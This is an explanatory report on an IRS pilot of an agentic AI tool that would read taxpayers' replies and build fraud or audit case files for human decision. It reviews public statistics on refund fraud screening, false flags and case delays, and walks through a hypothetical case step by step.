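# The IRS pilot of an agentic AI tool for processing potential fraud cases

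## What the IRS has said about the pilot

In November 2026, Jim Clifford, a director at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), said that the agency was piloting an AI tool for part of its work against refund fraud. IRS computer models already flag suspicious tax returns. After they flag a return, the new tool would read and summarize what the taxpayer sends in and assemble a case file, and an employee would then decide the case. Clifford called this agentic AI, a term for systems that pursue a goal through several steps and choose the next step themselves.

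Almost all public knowledge of the pilot comes from one news article, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026). It covers a panel discussion on 13 November and a short interview with Clifford that followed. Matt Bracken is editor in chief of FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the federal government.

### The remarks of 13 November

The panel was part of the Service Delivery and Experience Summit, a one-day conference in Reston, Virginia, organized by ACT-IAC, a nonprofit that brings federal officials together with technology companies. The day's theme, according to ACT-IAC's *Government Service Delivery in 2030 and Beyond* (2026), was how agencies can build AI into public services, from websites for citizens to "back-end analytics and decision-making frameworks". Clifford was discussing his work with that audience rather than launching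 a program, and he seems to have released no document with his remarks.

Clifford said on stage that the IRS now uses machine-learning models to pick out anomalies in tax returns. It sorts those returns into "buckets" and compares them with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. Clifford thinks the agency is "pretty good at" this front-end detection, and put its accuracy in thwarting identity theft refund fraud at 99%. He sees the use for agentic AI at the "back end", in the "rote steps" of audits and of fraud detection or remediation cases.

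In the interview, Clifford gave more detail about the "clerical, rote work" he had in mind. The tool would organize correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarize the pages the taxpayer sends, "build a case" and pass it to an employee once it is ready for a decision. He said "making judgments" will always be for a human, and that the tool addresses the "constraints" on how fast employees can work. Those constraints have tightened with the loss of staff. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the IRS workforce fell by a quarter during 2025, from 100,000 people to about 75,000, though nothing in Bracken's article shows Clifford connecting the pilot with the cuts.

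Clifford had no timeline for deployment. He expects the IRS to extend the tool to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful". He also said he would like the law to let federal agencies share more data with one another, which he thinks they could now do safely.

### Refunds, fraud and audits

US employers withhold income tax from each paycheck and send it to the government. After the year ends, the taxpayer files a return, a form that reports income and calculates the tax due. If the employer withheld too much, the IRS refunds the difference. Some tax credits are "refundable", which means the IRS pays them even to people who owe no tax. The best known is the Earned Income Tax Credit, for workers with low and moderate incomes.

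A refund depends on what the return claims, so a false return can produce a payment. In identity theft refund fraud, someone files a return in another person's name, usually with a stolen Social Security number, and collects the refund. Other fraudsters file in their own names and invent wages, withholding or credits.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent auditor of the IRS, described the usual course of an identity theft case in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). A filter flags the return, and the IRS generally holds the refund while it checks its own data. If the data confirm the taxpayer and the return, the IRS lets the return go through without contacting anyone. If they do not, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to confirm their identity and the information on the return, either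 online, by phone, in person or by mail. The IRS then processes the return, or removes it if the taxpayer cannot confirm their identity or says the return is not theirs. Clifford wants the tool to speed up fraud casework, which is everything between the flag and that final decision.

An audit is different, although it can look much the same to the taxpayer. In an audit, the IRS checks whether the income, deductions and credits on a return are right. Even taxpayers who have given their true identity may have to prove, for example, that a child lived with them for most of the year. The IRS conducts many audits entirely by mail. It asks for documents, the taxpayer sends copies, and an examiner reads them.

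Clifford's unit, Return Integrity and Compliance Services, does both kinds of work. It is "the only enforcement function" in the Taxpayer Services division, according to the IRS's *1.1.13 Taxpayer Services* (2025), a chapter of the agency's internal manual. One of its branches screens returns that may be false and stops fraudulent refunds. Another runs audits by mail from five sites, and most of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit. Clifford also oversees the Security Summit, a partnership against identity theft with state tax agencies, tax software companies and tax professionals, according to a June 2026 press release from the IRS (2026).

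His phrase about audits, detection and remediation covers all of this, and he did not say which branch the pilot serves. Judging by the tasks he listed, a tool that reads "pages" would have at least as much to do in audits by mail as in identity checks. Mail audits bring in leases, school records, pay stubs and letters of explanation. IRS managers told TIGTA that most taxpayers who must confirm their identity do it online, where there may be no letter to read and little to summarize. This is an inference from how the two kinds of case work, and Clifford's main subject was still fraud.

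### Models that score and models that read

Two sorts of software appear in Clifford's account, and both go by the name of AI.

The models that flag returns are a long-established kind of machine-learning model. Engineers train such a model on past returns whose outcome the IRS knows. The model learns which combinations of entries tended to go with fraud, then gives each new return a numerical score. In audit selection, according to the personal finance magazine Money, a tool trained on historical audit data gives each return a "risk score", and a person reviews the result before the IRS decides whether to audit.

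Reading a taxpayer's letter takes a different kind of machine-learning model, called a large language model. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, then train it further to follow instructions. It can, for example, summarize a letter, a lease and a utility bill in three sentences. Clifford did not name the type of model in the pilot, but organizations now ordinarily use large language models to summarize free-form letters, so the tool very likely contains one.

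The IRS has to test summaries differently from scoring models. It can check a scoring model by counting, over thousands of returns, how many of the flagged ones turned out to be legitimate. Summaries have no ready-made count like this. Someone has to compare a summary with the taxpayer's pages, because it can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one document that would have settled the case.

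### Whether the tool has touched a real case

Bracken's article is ambiguous about how far along the pilot is. In the headline, he wrote that the IRS "eyes" the tool, and in the first sentence that it "is piloting" the tool. Further down, he wrote that the agency "is exploring how to use" agentic AI and that the pilot is in development "on another workstream". Near the end, he called the tool a "likely" assist that the IRS "has coming". Clifford's description of the tasks begins with "What we want". In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), Kerry Thornhill, who researches how people can challenge institutions' decisions about them, noted that the headline and first sentence conflict and that this leaves open whether the IRS has yet used the tool on any taxpayer's case.

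At least three situations fit this wording. Employees may be using the tool on a small number of live cases. They may be running it on closed cases, where nobody's refund depends on the result, and comparing its case files with the ones people made at the time. Or developers may still be building it. Most of the wording suggests one of the last two, since Clifford described what the IRS wants from the tool and a test it has yet to pass. But "piloting", Bracken's most direct statement about the tool's status, normally implies some kind of use. The word can also have a formal meaning, since the IRS's AI policy provides for certifying and overseeing pilots of "high-impact" AI. Clifford did not say whether he meant it in that sense.

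The phrase "another workstream" is equally vague. Clifford may have meant a team in his directorate's Business Performance Lab, whose duties in the IRS manual include developing new technology for catching improper refunds. Or he may have meant the agency's central technology staff or a contractor. If the team is outside his directorate, he does not run the trial himself, which might explain why he described the tool's purpose clearly in public but said little about its progress.

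### What is not public

Clifford's remarks are good evidence of what the IRS intends. They are much weaker evidence of what the tool does, because he gave no facts on the following points:

- **Vendor and model.** He did not say who is building the tool or which AI model it uses.
- **Access to IRS systems.** A tool that can only read a scanned reply is a modest thing. One that can also look up a taxpayer's account, or change it, could do far more good and far more damage.
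- **Cases.** The number of cases in the pilot is unknown, and so is their type.
- **Test results.** There are no published error rates or time savings, and no definition of "proven to be successful".
- **Timetable.** Clifford had no date for deployment and gave none for the end of the pilot.
- **The original pages.** Employees may see the taxpayer's own documents beside the summary, or they may see only the summary. Thornhill put this question first among the things Bracken's article leaves open.
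- **Records and notice.** Contestability also raised whether the IRS keeps the summary, the material behind it and the version of the tool, and whether it tells taxpayers that it used one.

No later IRS statement appears to have filled these gaps by early December 2026. A few older documents come near the subject.

Each federal agency must keep an inventory of its AI uses and, with exceptions, publish it. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, released its inventory early in 2026. According to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, it listed 61 uses at the IRS, two of them agentic. One would check the code behind the agency's cloud systems for security and compliance failures, and the other would decide where to route taxpayers' mail after scanning. Both were in "pre-deployment". The mail router is closest to what Clifford described because it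 also handles paper that taxpayers send in, but it only routes documents, and neither tool summarizes replies or builds case files.

The pilot's absence from that list proves little, because Treasury published the list months before Clifford spoke and it covers only some of the IRS's uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had access to the full inventory. GAO (2026) counted 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. A trial of an anti-fraud tool could plausibly fall into either category.

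No public evidence indicates whether the IRS built the tool itself, used Salesforce's software, or hired another company. Salesforce is a possible vendor because one of its executives told Axios in November 2025 that the IRS would use Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents, for "case summarization and search", which sounds much like Clifford's tool. But the executive named three offices, and Clifford's unit was not among them: the Office of Chief Counsel, where the agency's lawyers work; the Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people who have problems with the IRS; and the Office of Appeals. The IRS may have extended Agentforce to fraud casework since then.

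The most closely related contract notice dates from mid-2026. OrangeSlices AI's *IRS RFI Seeks Industry Input on Expanding Enterprise File Storage Platform* describes an IRS request for companies' ideas on a system that turns paper and faxed correspondence into digital files. The IRS receives millions of such pages a year, still handles many of them manually, and wants 18 more digital workflows on the platform. The platform has a thin connection to Clifford's staff, in that the IRS's *1.4.10 Return Integrity & Verification Operation Managers Guide* (2026) lists Enterprise File Storage among the tools that managers in the fraud-screening branch must know. Any software that reads taxpayers' replies needs them in digital form, so the platform could one day supply them to the pilot, although the notice does not mention the pilot.

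The same guide is weak evidence about timing. It took effect on 1 October 2026, six weeks before the summit, and the IRS had revised it to replace an old fraud detection system with a new one called COMPASS. It covers how managers should track cases and review their employees' work, but has nothing about an AI agent that prepares case files. The IRS would probably have needed instructions on the tool if the branch had been using it routinely by then. A small trial, or one in the branch that audits by mail, could have gone ahead without them.

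## Detecting fraud and processing a fraud case

Clifford divides the IRS's work against refund fraud into a "front door", where computer systems screen returns and hold the suspicious ones, and a "back end", where employees deal with the people who filed them. The pilot is part of the back end, so it could affect how long those people wait and how carefully the IRS reads what they send, but it would not affect which returns the IRS holds.

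### How the IRS screens a return

In 2018, GAO called the Return Review Program the IRS's primary system for catching invalid refunds before paying them. According to GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), the IRS credits the program with preventing $88 billion in invalid refunds from 2018 through 2024. Some of these refunds may not have been fraudulent, because a refund is also invalid when a taxpayer claims too much by mistake.

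The IRS screens a return before it "posts" the return, or records it on the taxpayer's account. The IRS sends the refund only after posting, so holding the return also holds the refund.

The software runs each return through filters. Each filter is a set of criteria, and the software flags any return that meets them. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) lists some of the factors the identity theft filters use: the income and withholding on the return, whether the person had to file, the person's age and filing history, and whether the person is in prison. For example, a hypothetical return in the name of a nine-year-old with $80,000 in wages should meet several of these criteria.

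The filters also rely on minimum dollar amounts, which the IRS adjusts, according to TIGTA's *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). As a result, they tend to select returns with large refunds. Those selected in 2024 and 2025 claimed about $11,000 on average, roughly three times an ordinary refund.

The number of filters is unclear. TIGTA counted 76 identity theft filters for the 2025 filing season in its May 2026 audit, but its June report listed 295 for the same season and 294 for 2026. Neither report explains the difference, though one may count groups of rules and the other individual rules. The reports also do not explain how the filters work with the machine-learning models that Clifford mentioned. Fraud detection systems commonly use a model's score as one criterion among several.

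The IRS then compares the flagged returns in Clifford's "buckets" with other data. TIGTA found that the IRS resolved 955,000 identity theft selections in 2024 and 2025 without sending anyone a notice. The IRS also runs a weekly analysis that drops returns with a low probability of identity theft. From 2023 through 2025, it released almost 634,000 returns this way without confirming who had filed them.

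For other kinds of refund fraud, the most useful data come from employers, banks and pension funds. They must report to the IRS what they paid each person and how much tax they withheld. If a return claims $9,000 of withholding and the employer reported $900, the IRS has good reason to stop the refund. But the IRS can only make this comparison once it has the employer's form.

The IRS therefore receives many returns before the forms it needs to check them. In 2026, it began accepting returns on 26 January, while employers had until 31 January to send in wage statements. The deadline for forms on pensions and gambling winnings is 31 March, and many people have their refund by then. In the 2024 season, according to TIGTA, the IRS lacked the matching form for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension or retirement income. Those 15 million returns claimed more than $46 billion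 in refunds. Reading letters faster would do little to solve this problem, but the IRS estimates that earlier deadlines could protect another $944 million over ten years, and it agreed with TIGTA's recommendation to ask for legislation.

### Warnings from outside the IRS

The filters rely partly on information from the Security Summit, the IRS's partnership with states and the tax industry, which Clifford oversees. A tax software company may notice a thousand returns from one internet address before the IRS does, and a state may see the same false employer on many state returns. The partners share these warnings through a portal run by what TIGTA calls the Information Security Analysis Center.

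TIGTA counted 312 alerts to the IRS in fiscal year 2025, as of August. Of these, 94 led the IRS to act, such as by adjusting a filter or reviewing particular accounts, and the other 218 needed no action. In an earlier case, in June 2024, the IRS added filters aimed at certain tax preparers after a state agency alerted it. The IRS estimates that the center has helped protect almost $278 million in revenue since 2017. That is small compared with the $7 billion in identity theft refunds that the IRS says it stopped in 2024 and 2025 alone, though alerts may also help in ways that the estimate doesn't include.

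Cohn (2026), in *IRS takes new approach to fighting ID theft and tax fraud*, reported in June that the IRS was restructuring the partnership's framework. Clifford also wants more data sharing between agencies. Each additional source of data gives the IRS another chance to clear or stop a return without writing to the taxpayer.

### The claim of 99% accuracy

According to Bracken's article, Clifford attributed his figure of 99% for identity theft refund fraud to "all estimates and studies" but did not name any.

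His wording best fits the IRS's Identity Theft Taxonomy, the agency's own estimate, in dollars, of how much identity thieves tried to obtain, how much the IRS kept from them, and how much it paid out. Accounting Today's *IRS Working on Taxpayer Authentication to Combat Identity Theft-Related Tax Fraud* reported that, for 2013, the IRS estimated it had prevented $24.2 billion in fraudulent refunds and paid $5.8 billion, a success rate of about 81%. The IRS may have improved a great deal since then, but it does not seem to have published a recent edition that shows 99%.

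The 99% figure matches a different statistic. Heather Hill, then the acting head of TIGTA, wrote in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the IRS stopped refunds for 99% of the fraudulent returns it identified in the 2025 filing season, which saved more than $2 billion. According to TIGTA's June 2026 report, the IRS had identified 32,875 returns that belonged to known fraud schemes by the end of February and had stopped 32,515 of them, which is also 99%. But TIGTA lists those returns separately from identity theft, which was Clifford's subject.

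A percentage of identified returns also leaves out the fraud that nobody noticed. Suppose thieves file 200 false returns, and the IRS notices 100 of them and stops 99. It has stopped 99% of the fraudulent returns it identified, but the thieves have still collected 101 refunds.

Clifford was probably referring to the Taxonomy or a successor to it, because he spoke of estimates and of attempted fraud. In that case, his 99% is a share of dollars. But his wording is the only evidence for this, and he may have confused the two statistics or rounded a figure that the IRS has not released.

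The IRS can stop a much larger share of fraudulent dollars than of fraudulent returns, especially because its filters concentrate on large refunds. In another hypothetical case, thieves file one false return for $100,000 and nine for $1,000 each. If the IRS stops only the large one, it has stopped 10% of the returns and 92% of the money. In 2016 GAO criticized the IRS's estimates for leaving out returns below certain refund amounts. It also pointed out that the estimate of protected money was based on the number of times the IRS caught a fraudulent return, so the same return could be counted more than once.

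A year later, TIGTA found a similar fault and concluded that the IRS had overstated its protected revenue. TIGTA also searched for fraud that the filters had missed and found 568,329 potentially fraudulent returns for tax year 2013, with refunds of more than $1.6 billion. The IRS has since changed its filters and receives wage statements earlier, so these old results do not refute Clifford's claim, but they show how much such an estimate depends on the fraud that the IRS knows about. TIGTA (2018) gave the Taxonomy's result for 2016 as a range of dollars, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single percentage.

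### How many honest people get a flag

Even if the IRS does stop 99% of identity theft refund fraud, it could still be flagging many people by mistake.

If 1 million of 100 million returns are fraudulent, filters that catch 99% of them will flag 990,000 fraudulent returns. If the filters also wrongly flag 1% of the 99 million honest returns, they will flag another 990,000. Half of all the flags then fall on honest people, even though both rates sound excellent. The share of wrong flags rises when fraud is rarer. With 200,000 fraudulent returns and the same two rates, the filters flag 198,000 fraudulent returns and 998,000 honest ones, so about five flags in six are wrong.

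The real figures for identity theft are close to the first case. TIGTA reported that 52% of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate, down from 55% in 2023. From 2018 through 2022 the average was 59%, and the share was never below 47% in any year. In calendar year 2024 the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns people filed.

Both percentages are correct, but people often confuse them. The 1.4% is the chance that an ordinary taxpayer is wrongly flagged. The 52% is the chance that a flagged taxpayer is honest, and it matters more for the pilot because the tool would handle only flagged cases. About half of the taxpayers in the identity theft cases have done nothing wrong, so a tool that assembled each case file on the assumption that the flag was right would be mistaken in about half of them. The share of honest taxpayers is probably higher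 among those who answer the IRS's letter, since a thief often cannot pass the check and may not try.

The IRS had confirmed only a small part of the other 48% as identity theft. Of the 4.4 million returns selected in 2024, 2.4 million were legitimate, and the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as identity theft by late December. It had neither cleared nor confirmed the remaining 1.8 million or so. Some of these were surely false returns whose filers never replied. Others may have come from honest people who did not receive the letter, did not understand it or gave up on the phone line. TIGTA does not separate the two groups, so the true share of honest taxpayers could be above 52%.

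TIGTA's audit also shows that tightening a filter can hold up more legitimate returns. After noticing growing fraud among returns with a certain feature, which TIGTA redacted in the public version, the IRS stopped exempting those returns from some filters. The number selected rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The IRS therefore held about 70,000 more returns that might be false and about 115,000 more that were legitimate.

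The IRS defends this sort of trade-off by comparing the harm on each side. Its Taxpayer Services division told TIGTA that confirming your identity is a burden, but a smaller one than finding that a thief's return has posted to your account, which takes about 18 months to clear up. The comparison is fair within limits, and it supports a system that flags more honest people than thieves. How many more depends on how burdensome the identity check is in practice, and therefore on how the IRS handles the cases. The IRS could justify many more false alarms if it cleared honest people within a day than if it made them wait for months.

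### Losses in the billions and attempts by the billion

Two very large numbers accompany Clifford's remarks in Bracken's article, and neither measures the problem that the pilot addresses.

Bracken cites GAO's estimate that the government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. The estimate covers all federal tax fraud, detected or not. GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year* (2026) describes three broad types, which are taxpayers misreporting income or expenses to lower their tax, preparers falsifying their clients' returns, and identity theft. GAO built the range from simulations, using data from 2018 through 2024. The simulations covered cases that the courts or the IRS had dealt with, potential fraud within the "tax gap" (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time), and the "shadow economy" (business that people deliberately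 hide from the government).

The result is between 2% and 6% of all federal tax owed. Much of this fraud doesn't involve a refund. For example, a builder who takes cash and never files a return has made no refund claim for a filter to flag, and there is no letter for an AI tool to summarize. GAO's summary gives no separate figure for identity theft. The estimate is a reason to take tax fraud seriously, but it can't be used to work out how much the pilot might save.

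GAO also found that the IRS has no agency-wide strategy against fraud and no office in charge of one, so an improvement in Clifford's unit will not necessarily fit with the work of auditors and criminal investigators elsewhere in the agency.

In Bracken's article, Clifford also said that the IRS faces about 1 billion attempts a month by fraudsters to obtain information. The attempts cannot be false returns, because the IRS expected only about 164 million individual returns in all of 2026. Clifford did not define an attempt, but the volume suggests automated traffic, such as programs that try stolen passwords on IRS websites thousands of times an hour. He explained that, to fraudsters, "your tax returns are gold." A thief who has last year's return knows the victim's employer, income and children, and can write a false return that looks like the real one. The attempts therefore contribute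 to refund fraud, but stopping them is a computer security task outside the pilot.

### Four kinds of case

If the IRS cannot clear a flagged return using its own data, the case goes to the back end. TIGTA calls the route a return takes from there a "treatment stream," which may be what Clifford meant by "buckets." Four kinds of case matter for the pilot, and they differ in what the IRS has to find out and who holds the evidence.

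| Kind of case | What the IRS needs to find out | Who usually has the evidence | How the case ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Did the person named on the return file it? | The taxpayer | The IRS processes the return or removes it |
| Wage and withholding check | Did the employer really pay and withhold these amounts? | The employer | The IRS releases the refund or stops it |
| Audit by mail | Does the taxpayer qualify for the credits and deductions? | The taxpayer | The IRS accepts the return or changes the tax |
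| Identity theft victim's case | Which return is genuine, and what does the IRS owe the victim? | The victim and the IRS | The IRS corrects the account and pays any refund |

One return can pass through more than one of these reviews. A taxpayer who has proved her identity may still have to wait while the IRS checks her wages, and may then face an audit over a tax credit.

These cases are only some of the returns that the IRS holds up. It suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing in the 2026 filing season, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who heads an independent IRS office that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress. The previous year it suspended over 13 million, of which its filters had flagged about 2.1 million for possible identity theft (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2025). Many of the others probably had ordinary errors, such as a missing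 form.

### One return through the identity check

A hypothetical taxpayer, Dana, moved to another state and changed jobs in 2025. She files online in early February 2026 and claims a $6,000 refund. Her new address, new employer and unusually large refund resemble a pattern from earlier thefts, so a filter selects her return.

The IRS holds the refund and compares the return with its own data. Her new employer's wage statement has not arrived, so the comparison is inconclusive, and the IRS sends her the letter asking for confirmation. TIGTA found that the IRS sent 3.7 million such letters in 2024 and 2.8 million in 2025 up to November.

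If Dana cannot open an IRS online account, she can call a special IRS phone line. The line received about 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, employees answered 19% of them, after an average wait of 20 minutes. That was the lowest rate among the ten busiest IRS lines. Some people called more than once, so the share of people who eventually got through may have been higher than 19%.

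She can also make an appointment at a local IRS office, though about half of the 353 offices had only one or two employees in February 2026. Or she can mail copies of her documents, which the pilot's AI tool would read and summarize.

The check covers both Dana's identity and her return. A thief may know her Social Security number but not what she reported two years ago. If the IRS removes the return, it also puts an identity theft marker on her account. An honest person who fails the check is therefore treated like a thief, at least until the IRS reviews the case again.

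Dana passes the check, and the IRS posts her return. TIGTA found that in 2023 and 2024 this took an average of 13 days after the taxpayer passed the check. The IRS "strives" to process the return within nine weeks, according to TIGTA's June report. If the IRS has no other questions about the return, it then sends her refund.

The 13 days do not include the time before Dana passed the check. TIGTA did not measure how long people take to receive the letter, reach the IRS and prove their identity. Across all types of suspended returns, the National Taxpayer Advocate counted more than 1 million taxpayers whose refunds did not arrive within the normal time in the 2026 season. They waited about five and a half weeks on average.

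These figures suggest that a reading tool could do only a limited amount for someone like Dana. Her longest delay may come from unanswered phone calls, and an AI tool that summarizes letters does not answer calls. It would help directly only with the minority who reply on paper, though it could help others indirectly if the IRS moved employees from paperwork to the phones.

### When the IRS doubts the wages

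In a wage and withholding check, the IRS may have no doubt about who filed. The question is whether the numbers are real.

The natural way to check such returns is to wait for the employer's form. IRS managers told TIGTA that in 2026 they extended the time they suspend these returns so that they could receive more of the forms before deciding what to do. They said this was why the number of identified scheme returns fell from 58,276 in late February 2025 to 32,875 a year later. By their account, the drop reflects postponed decisions rather than less fraud or worse detection.

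Waiting protects honest people from a hasty refusal but delays their refunds. TIGTA's report does not give the number of honest taxpayers whose refunds the IRS held for this check, or the average length of the hold. Data on the scheme returns can't stand in for these figures, because the IRS had already judged those returns fraudulent.

When a case is missing an employer's form, reading the taxpayer's letters faster will not make the form arrive sooner. The pilot could matter when the form never arrives or contradicts the return and the taxpayer sends pay stubs and bank statements to prove the job was real, because someone then has to compare those documents with the IRS's data. The number of cases that reach that point is not public.

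### Audits by mail

In an audit by mail, the examiner checks the taxpayer's documents against the legal conditions for the credit or deduction, then accepts the claim, asks for more documents, or proposes a change to the tax. The taxpayer can dispute the proposed change.

The IRS began over 120,000 fewer audits of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, which drew on the Taxpayer Advocate's figures. The recent reports from TIGTA and the National Taxpayer Advocate on refunds and identity theft don't give the total number of audits by mail or the average wait for an answer.

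The evidence of delay in handling mail is less exact. Accounting Today reported tax professionals' complaints that, during the 2026 season, IRS computers kept sending out notices on schedule while the replies to earlier ones "still sat unread in IRS offices". These complaints concern IRS notices in general, but the problem is serious in an audit, where an unread reply can look the same as no reply. Software that read each response on the day it arrived would be useful even if its summaries were mediocre, because it could alert the IRS that the taxpayer had answered and stop the next notice.

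Taxpayers can upload their replies to many notices, and the IRS received almost 1.5 million of these uploads from 2021 to 2025. But Hill found that many IRS programs had no system for working on them electronically, so employees printed them and handled them as paper. An AI tool needs the uploaded file or a good scan. If the IRS connected its uploads to its case systems, it could get some of the time savings without AI.

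Cases can also stall between offices. Cohn (2026), in *IRS referrals get bogged down*, covered a report that the IRS's process for referring taxpayers' inquiries between units leads to delays and lost referrals. A tool used within one unit does not address this problem unless it also tracks cases after they leave that unit.

### Victims of identity theft

Taxpayers wait longest when the IRS fails to catch a thief's return before posting it and paying the refund. When the real taxpayer then tries to file, the IRS already has a return under that Social Security number. The victim has to report the theft, and the case goes to the Identity Theft Victim Assistance program.

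Employees there have to work out which return is genuine, remove the false entries from the account, process the real return and pay any refund due. They may also have to reverse other effects of the false return, such as a bill for tax on wages the victim never earned. If the IRS resolves the case before the next filing season, it automatically gives the victim a six-digit number to put on future returns, which makes it harder for a thief to file in the victim's name again. Other taxpayers can also ask for a number. The IRS had issued 6.6 million of these numbers for 2026 by the start of March, according to TIGTA.

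The Taxpayer Services division told TIGTA that a victim's case takes about 18 months. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, put it at about 20 months in June 2026, with more than half a million cases pending at the end of the filing season. She has called the delays "unconscionable" and wants the IRS to reduce them substantially in the coming year. For a family that depends on its refund for rent, the delay can do more harm than a false flag during the initial screening.

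Clifford may have had these victims in mind when he spoke of a "fraud remediation case", though he did not say so. Their cases fit his description of the tool fairly well, because the employee has to gather two returns, employers' records and the victim's own papers before deciding anything. But no public figure shows how much of the 20 months goes into reading and assembling those papers. If a case sits untouched in a queue for 19 months, a tool that cuts the employee's work from four hours to two could let the IRS clear the queue about twice as fast. If most of the time goes into waiting for other offices or for corrections to old computer records, the tool would make little difference to the victim.

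## What makes an AI tool agentic

The tool could take over more or less of this work depending partly on what kind of software it is. Clifford called it agentic, a word that vendors and officials use for anything from a program that writes summaries to one that handles a whole case.

An AI system is agentic if it pursues a goal through several steps, chooses each step based on what it has found so far, and uses tools such as databases or document readers. Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. The model receives the goal, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. It then writes a request, such as a search for a wage statement. Ordinary software carries out the search and adds the result to the record, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or when the loop reaches a limit the developers set.

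Unlike other software, an agent chooses its own next step. As a rough test, if a programmer could have written down the whole sequence of steps before the taxpayer's letter arrived, the job doesn't need an agent, although it may still need a language model.

Published definitions are looser. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes agents as AI systems that, besides creating content, "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of agents already in use, treats agency as a matter of degree. The IRS's February AI policy (2026) counts "an intelligent software agent" as one form of AI but does not define agentic AI. Neither does *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the instructions from the White House budget office (OMB) on how agencies should list their AI uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*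 (2026), IRS officials described the definition of AI itself as a moving target. Clifford's choice of word therefore does not commit the IRS to any particular design.

### Four kinds of software that resemble an agent

A scoring model takes in a return and puts out a number. FedScoop reported, for example, that one IRS tool combines the results of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud for a person to review. Another model looks for forged identity documents, according to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a review of the inventory by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. Neither model decides what to do about its result. An agent could use either as a tool, just as it might use a database.

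Scripted automation follows rules a programmer wrote in advance. For example, if a reply carries a certain notice number, the script attaches it to the matching case and changes the status to "response received". One common form, robotic process automation, repeats an employee's clicks and keystrokes in the same order every time. Federal policy does not count scripted automation as AI, because the definition the IRS uses excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", however many steps they take.

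People often confuse scripted automation with AI. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the Treasury and the IRS, lists robotic process automation among the agency's AI initiatives. The IRS has made similar mistakes, and GAO found that it had deleted some entries from its AI inventory because they were not AI. The label matters because IRS policy applies its AI rules only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. If the pilot combines a language model with scripts, those rules don't cover the scripts.

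A chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. According to NTU, 32 entries in GAO's published list of IRS AI uses are chatbots for taxpayers. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reported that a wrong answer from a chatbot could lead someone to file an incorrect return. The taxpayer can see the chatbot's answer and question it, but may never see the mistakes an agent makes when preparing a case file.

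The one-step summarizer is the hardest of the four to tell apart from what Clifford described. It takes in text and produces a shorter version. The IRS technology department is testing software that summarizes reports of computer problems, and some IRS officials have AI summaries of their meetings. OMB considers summarizing a long report so common that agencies may report such uses together, unless they are high-impact. A summarizer can only work with the text it receives, so if the fact that would settle a case is in an IRS database and not in the taxpayer's envelope, the summary will not contain it.

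### One case, step by step

The IRS has not published the design of the pilot's tool. The example below uses an invented taxpayer to show how an agent of this kind could plausibly work.

Marcus worked for Hillside, a dental practice, until a larger company, Lakeview, bought it at the end of June 2025, and then he worked for Lakeview. His return reports $40,000 in wages and $4,800 in withholding, and it claims a refund of about $2,100. Lakeview sent the IRS a wage statement for $20,000 in wages and $2,400 in withholding. Hillside closed without sending one, so half of the wages and withholding Marcus reported have no match. The IRS holds his refund and asks for proof.

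He mails six pages: a letter explaining the sale, a pay stub from each employer, two pages of bank statements and a note from Hillside's former office manager.

1. **Take in the reply.** A scanner turns the pages into images, and software uses the notice number to attach them to Marcus's case. Fixed rules are enough for this.
2. **Recognize each document.** A machine-learning model labels the first page a letter, the next two pay stubs, and so on. Every page goes through the same operation, so the system has no next step to choose.
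3. **Extract names, dates, addresses and amounts.** The Hillside stub is dated 13 June and shows $18,500 in wages and $2,200 in withholding for the year so far. The software again treats every page alike.
4. **Look up IRS records.** A script would fetch the same records in every case, such as the return and the wage statements. An agent could use what it has read in the letter. It could search for Hillside's quarterly payroll tax returns, which would help show whether Hillside was a real employer paying wages that spring. No programmer would have had to foresee the sale of a dental practice.
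5. **Find what is missing.** The Hillside stub ends before the last paycheck, which leaves $1,500 in wages and $200 in withholding without a document. A script can do the subtraction. An agent could then search the bank statements, where it finds a deposit from Hillside on 27 June of about the right size. It also has to choose between asking Marcus for the last stub and passing on the case with the gap marked.
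6. **Write the summary.** The language model writes half a page and gives a page number for each fact, so that an employee can check the deposit without reading all six pages. This is a single operation, although it can go wrong by omitting something important.
7. **Stop at the handover.** The system places the summary, the pages and the records it found in a case file and sends the file to an employee.

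The system may have to choose its next step when it looks up records, searches for gaps or stops. Clifford told Bracken that the handover should come when the employee is "really ready to make a decision", so something has to determine when a case is ready. Developers could write a checklist requiring, for example, one document for every disputed amount. Marcus's case would fail because one stub is missing, even though his bank statement probably contains the needed information. A model that judges readiness itself could hand over his case, but it could also hand over cases that are not ready.

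### Whether the work needs an agent

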